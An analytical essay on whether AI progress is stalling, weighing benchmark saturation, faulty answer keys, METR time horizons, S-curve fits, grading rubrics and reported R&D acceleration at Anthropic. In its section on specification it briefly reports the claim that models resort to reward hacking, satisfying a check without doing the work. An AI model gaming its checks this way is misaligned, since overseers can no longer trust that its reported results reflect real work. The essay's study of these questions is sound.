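Even Zvi Mowshowitz, an enthusiast, writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5. He recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. We would expect little difference in ordinary use whether or not the models' abilities had stalled, because a simple everyday request may leave a stronger model no room to do better.

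### The cost of saying exactly what you want

The programmer Jay Kruer accepts the results in mathematics but denies that they will spread to other fields. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer argues that AI companies know how to teach a model almost any specific task if someone can define good performance. If the task changes slightly, Kruer says, the model fails or resorts to reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the work. Kruer argues that only a rigorous specification prevents reward hacking, and that few people have both the knowledge of a field and the skill to write one.

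Writing a specification can also take more effort than the work itself. Kruer's example is chip design, where a typical processor project reportedly has about three specification and validation engineers for every designer. People often can't write the specification in advance, because they discover what they want while building it. The Navier-Stokes problem was an ideal case because mathematicians had spent decades examining the statement and a carefully audited checker was ready to verify the proof.

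The alternative is human review, which is slow and fallible. In 2024, reviewers missed a back door that a contributor had slipped into xz, a widely used compression tool. Kruer concludes that only three kinds of firm can let models work unsupervised: those that lose little when a model fails, those with a few narrow tasks and clear safeguards, and those that already pay for rigorous specification, as in chip design or drug discovery.

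The part about specification has held up well. Mathematicians still disagree about whether OpenAI's theorem fully answers the Navier-Stokes prize question, so even in the best case there was some doubt about what the proof had to show. The Riemann proof, which came two months after Kruer's post, had a similarly exact statement and also fits the argument.

The claim that models work only on tasks very close to those in their training is harder to defend. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as reporting that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it never explicitly trained for, and that it beat most specialised systems on a simulated two-arm robot. It is easy to check whether a robot has unscrewed a bottle cap, though, so this still isn't the kind of vague work Kruer has in mind. Kruer also points out that software firms keep hiring weak programmers who would score far below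 the models on benchmarks. That fits the argument, but firms might also keep hiring them because they are slow to reorganise, or because programmers spend much of their time on things other than programming.

The demand for rigorous specification also sets a standard that people don't meet. Companies often let employees act on vague instructions, and a person planted the xz back door. A firm needs to know how often the model goes wrong compared with an employee, how bad the mistakes are and who notices them. Kruer gives no figures for any of these.

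### Sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam calculates the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. The length is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

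Naam's explanation is close to Kruer's. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which selects for problems that are tidier than the work inside a company.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times programmers with general skills, and someone who knows the particular project may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applies, the models still fall short by a factor of three or four. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate, based on a rule of thumb that every five points on Epoch AI's capability index double the 80% time horizon. A five-point error would therefore double or halve the gap.

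The choice of 80% makes the models look especially weak. If failures occurred at a constant rate, starting from 80% success at 16 minutes, success at three hours would be about 8%, far below the 46% that OpenAI estimated for tasks of two to four hours. So task length can't be the main reason for failure. The models probably fail many of the short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a request that leaves out something the employee took for granted. That would be an example of Majumdar's reliability ceiling, which a better prompt can raise.

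Naam's data are the best available evidence that benchmarks overstate what models can do in ordinary work, but they are poor evidence of a plateau, because OpenAI's figure was still rising slowly between June and October. Four months is also a short period. Employees may hand over harder or vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down, or learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would push it up.

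### Grades in place of a check

The main reply to both Kruer and Mastroianni is that work can be measured without a proof checker. Experts can list what a good result should contain, and people or other models can grade against the list. Artificial Analysis runs several tests of this kind. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and FrontierCode grades a program on whether the maintainers of a real project would accept it. In principle, a developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, just as it uses test suite results.

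Graded work appears to be improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test of long professional projects, and that on a set of legal assignments it passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI has an interest in reporting good results for its own model.

Independent results for GPT-6 Astra, the September model, are more mixed. Artificial Analysis compares some finished work in pairs and converts the outcomes into Elo ratings. On simulated projects lasting several weeks, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the usual formula corresponds to winning 63% of comparisons, though graders liked the presentation of its work less. On another set of professional tasks it scored about 45 points lower, so it would be expected to win only 44% of comparisons with the older model. It also took about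 half as many steps on those tasks, and may have done less work. Lean, by contrast, checks only whether a proof is valid, so a judge's taste in presentation can't affect the result.

Grading can also miss the most important errors. A memo can meet every item on a lawyer's list and still rest on a case that doesn't exist, and training a model on the list alone would not penalize this. The legal test therefore now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, such as an invented citation, even if it meets every criterion. Three judges mark each submission and compare it with the source documents.

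Careful graders can therefore do part of what a proof checker does, at least in law and medicine, where experts mostly agree on what a good answer must include and can look up the facts. Mastroianni's objection is much stronger for essays. A physician can list what a reply about chest pain must mention, but nobody has written a similar list for an essay worth reading, and a model trained on the scores of graders with bad taste would write worse essays as its scores rose.

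## How could a true plateau be told from ordinary progress?

A flat line on a chart of scores may mean that models have stopped improving, that the test has no hard questions left, or that companies haven't released their best models. Each explanation predicts different results elsewhere, such as on harder tests or from other developers' models.

### Worn-out tests

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models. They call a test saturated if its scores no longer separate the top models and are close to the highest level the test seems to allow, and stagnated if the scores bunch together well below that level. Stagnation may come from a weakness the models share or from faults in the test.

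To measure this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

An index of 1 means a tie, and an index near 0 means the test separates the models clearly. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 tests, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

"Nearly half" depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. They use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, so that very large tests don't get artificially low indices. That makes the uncertainty about four points and the index 0.78, which they class as high. With all 10,000 questions, the uncertainty would be 0.4 points and the index practically zero. When they tried the full number of questions, the ranking of the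 tests changed little, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five.

The formula also doesn't account for how high the scores are. If the two models scored 31% and 29%, the index would rise to 0.91, even though the best model had failed more than two thirds of the questions. The study therefore shows that many popular tests are poor at ranking the best models, not that models have mastered 29 of them.

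Older tests tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 tests had private questions.

When a test becomes too easy for models, requiring a higher success rate can make it useful again. When people said that Claude Mythos Preview had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure, Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

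*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) seems to mistake the saturation of a test for a slowdown in progress. It reports diminishing returns because the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100, so even a model that started from zero could gain 16.1 points a year for only about six years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum score, the record rose by about 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025.

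### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 5% of a test's official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. If one model scores 90% and its successor scores 94%, that four-point gain means real errors have fallen from about five per 100 questions to one. The next model can gain only about one more point.

A score well above 95% would be a warning sign that the model may have seen the answer key in its training data, because a model can score that high only by matching some of the key's wrong answers.

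Audits have found error rates much higher than 5%. In the airline customer-service test described earlier, 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors. If those errors made all 24 tasks impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 52%. A developer might then spend months trying to fix failures that no model could avoid.

Akhtar and colleagues give another example from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions, which was partly why scores had levelled off. Of the 60 tests Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. Those 40 were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were also almost two years older on average, so the problems may not be the cause.

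### A collapse on puzzles

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* reported what looked like a limit of the models themselves. The researchers compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. They used puzzles that could be made larger step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero, which the researchers described as a fundamental limitation.

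*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests didn't separate limits on reasoning from limits on answer length, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. One of its two authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but the objections don't depend on who wrote them. Every model scores zero on an unsolvable puzzle, even a model that correctly explains why the puzzle can't be solved.

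The effect of a length limit can be calculated. Suppose each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes ten tokens to write and a model can write 64,000 tokens. A puzzle with 12 discs needs 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens. Any model with this limit that had to list all the moves would score zero at 13 discs, even if it could work out each move correctly.

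Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, though. Reasoning models already failed with a few more than six discs, and eight discs take only 255 moves, so they were making mistakes in lists that easily fit. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 discs once its designers had supplied the strategy, which shows that a system built from language models could get past the point where those models collapsed.

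The reply says that a good test should distinguish reasoning from "typing". That is reasonable for finding out whether a model understands the puzzle, but typing also matters for output precision, because someone who asks for 255 moves can't use an answer with a mistake at move 90. Apple's researchers found a real weakness in models that write out a long solution in one go, but their test exaggerated it and their conclusion was too general.

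### Two curves that start alike

Even a perfect test can't show from early data alone whether growth will continue. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period. An S-curve begins almost identically, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. Its growth is fastest at the inflection point. In the simplest kind of S-curve, this is at half the ceiling. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at nearly the same rate.

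| Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 34 | 48 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is only 8% lower. When the exponential reaches 50, the S-curve is about a third lower, which is visible if the measurements are good.

Measurements of time horizons aren't very reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. METR later put it at 49 minutes, after enlarging its set of tasks and correcting a mistake in its analysis.

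METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. Without data from a slowdown, tiny changes in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The dispute over METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 models that had led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, which they placed on 6 June 2025. If the fit is right, growth had already been slowing for eight months when they published the paper.

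The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two teams minimised different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate that is twice the true value counts equally for a two-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so an error of one minute adds 1 to the total and an error of 60 minutes adds 3,600. The few newest models therefore largely determine their curve. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair, and wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to make a firm forecast.

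Doubling the height of their curve at its inflection point gives an estimate of its ceiling. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 137 minutes. If the curve was between those values at its inflection point in June, its ceiling was about four hours.

Later models passed the implied ceiling within months, even though the curve behind it had fitted the old data best. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's newer figures are somewhat higher for the older models too, with GPT-5 at about three hours, which would raise the implied ceiling to five or six hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exceeded even that, with an estimate of 17.4 hours, and the low end of its range was 8.5 hours.

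Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies a base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, by a factor for reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

They prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look like exponential growth if they begin at different times. As one technology levels off, the next is growing fastest, so growth stops only after the last one levels off. Further progress then depends on someone finding another improvement as important as reasoning, and the researchers say that past data can't be used to predict whether that will happen.

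This second forecast is almost the same as METR's until early July 2026, so the models that didn't fit the simple S-curve don't count against it. Its predictions after that date are hard to test because METR's original tasks no longer gave reliable estimates for new models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues found some abilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply in 2026, when base ability should have been levelling off. Supporters of the two-part model could reply that better pretraining was the next breakthrough, and they may be right. But if every new gain counts as another S-curve, no amount of growth could prove the model wrong.

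Progress can also slow without reaching a plateau. METR's original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* (2025), a forum post, put the doubling time of recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In one scenario it plots, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. The slowdown would be noticeable, but horizons would still more than triple every year.

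### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to avoid worn-out tests is to combine many tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for an index of mathematical ability, which it puts on the same scale as the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is

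1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

For a question with *a* = 1 and difficulty *b* = 0, a model's chance of answering correctly goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% as its ability rises from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The question barely distinguishes between models at the high end of this range, but one with a difficulty of 4 would still separate the strongest models. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

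The best score on the index barely rose for almost a year after GPT-4's release, but it had not reached a ceiling. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 126.2. Claude 3 Opus, the best model almost a year later, scored 126.5. OpenAI's o1 then reached 142.7 in December 2024.

Short pauses are even less informative. Between late April and early August 2026, the record rose from 161.7 to 162.5, while the earlier trend of 14 points a year would have added about four points. But each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. If there was a pause, it seems to have been brief, because Anthropic's unreleased model in November scored 16 points higher on its version of the index than Claude Fable 5, which had set the June record.

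Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checking how well each predicted later results, which is a stricter test than checking how well each fits data already seen. Two straight lines best described the main index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. None of the eight was an S-curve, though two could have shown a slowdown.

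The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Epoch AI also warns that the faster progress on the other measures may be limited to programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

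The choice of scale affects all these results. The same models improve linearly on Epoch AI's index and exponentially on METR's time horizon. AI ability has no scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that without such a scale, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall.

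The objection is convincing against claims about the exact shape of progress, but less so against the claim that progress has stopped. A new model that solves problems no earlier model could, without losing any other ability, is better on any sensible scale.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress has recently sped up comes from one company, Anthropic. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

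Growth on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI) that someone looking only at public models could argue there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. A gap between releases can therefore look like a plateau to outsiders while a company's internal models keep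 improving.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the speed-up comes from using AI in research. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

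METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within 12 months, and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would do so. However, its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

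METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a recovery from that period. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Neither point is evidence that models have stopped improving at checkable tasks.

### What each explanation predicts

A flat score has at least four possible causes besides chance. The table shows what other evidence we would expect from each, and from ordinary progress for comparison.

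| Explanation | Errors after someone audits the key | Harder questions | Loss on unseen text | Extra thinking time | Several developers at once | Checked and unchecked work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-out test | Few remain | Scores rise | Can keep falling | Helps only on harder tests | All bunch near the top score | Only the old test stalls |
| Ambiguous task | Judges disagree about what is an error | No help, but clearer questions raise scores | Can keep falling | Little help without more information | All stall at a similar level | Checked work can improve while unchecked work stalls |
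| Limit of the model | Many remain and stop falling | Scores stay flat | Flat if the limit lies in pretraining | Little or no help | All using the same method stall | Both stall if the limit is general |
| Lack of money or compute | Many remain and stop falling | Scores stay flat | Flat, except for those who can buy more compute | Still helps those who can pay | Richer developers keep improving | Both slow down |
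| Ordinary progress | Keep falling | Scores rise | Falls, sometimes after a pause | Helps on many tasks | Most improve, at different times | Both improve, perhaps at different speeds |

A limit of the model and a lack of compute are the hardest to separate, because both leave scores flat on a well-made test. If a developer with much more compute tried the same method and still made no progress, that would point to a limit of the model. Even then, a different method might get past it.

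The best data are on harder questions. In mathematics, the rise in FrontierMath scores and the open problems that models settled in 2026 show that models had not reached a limit by the end of 2025. Pretraining loss also fell in 2026, so its earlier level was not a floor.

Data on several developers exist too. The table below uses the scores that Epoch AI lists for individual models.

| Developer | Best score by 7 August 2025 | Best score by 2 August 2026 | Gain |
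|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 133.0 | 154.3 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 154.4 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 12 |
| Google | 145.8 | 154.6 | 9 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 153.9 | 7 |

All eight developers improved by more than the uncertainty in the scores. Those that started lowest mostly gained more, but the leaders improved too, which suggests that the others weren't just catching up with a ceiling. Between February and early August 2026, Google released mostly smaller models and its best score didn't change. A chart of Google's results alone might have suggested a plateau before its Gemini 4 models came out that autumn.

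Extra thinking time has helped much more in some tests than in others. It greatly increased the number of words models could add up in the running-total experiment, but did little or nothing to improve letter counting. In Apple's puzzles, it helped a lot at some sizes and little or not at all at others. A better test would give several generations of models the same audited questions with increasing amounts of time to reason. If the extra time helped each new generation less, even on questions that none of them had mastered, that would suggest a limit.

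Most of the evidence on work that no computer can check comes from a single point in time. Newsroom America reports that METR, in its November update, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such work, but telling whether they are improving would require scores for earlier models.

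METR's graph, the best-known chart of progress, can't fill that gap because computers score all of its original tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, as METR's original paper did, that none of those tasks involves working with other agents and that few heavily penalize mistakes. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. It has also found that models perform much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

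There is almost no data on how the number of real errors changes over time once the answer key has been corrected. The audits of the airline tasks and SWE-bench Verified found faults in the tests, but they don't provide a long record of models' remaining errors. Researchers could build one by having experts check several thousand everyday questions, keeping the questions private, and giving the same set to each new generation of models. They would need to publish the wrong answers as well as the scores, so that others could see whether the remaining errors were in the models' answers or in the key.
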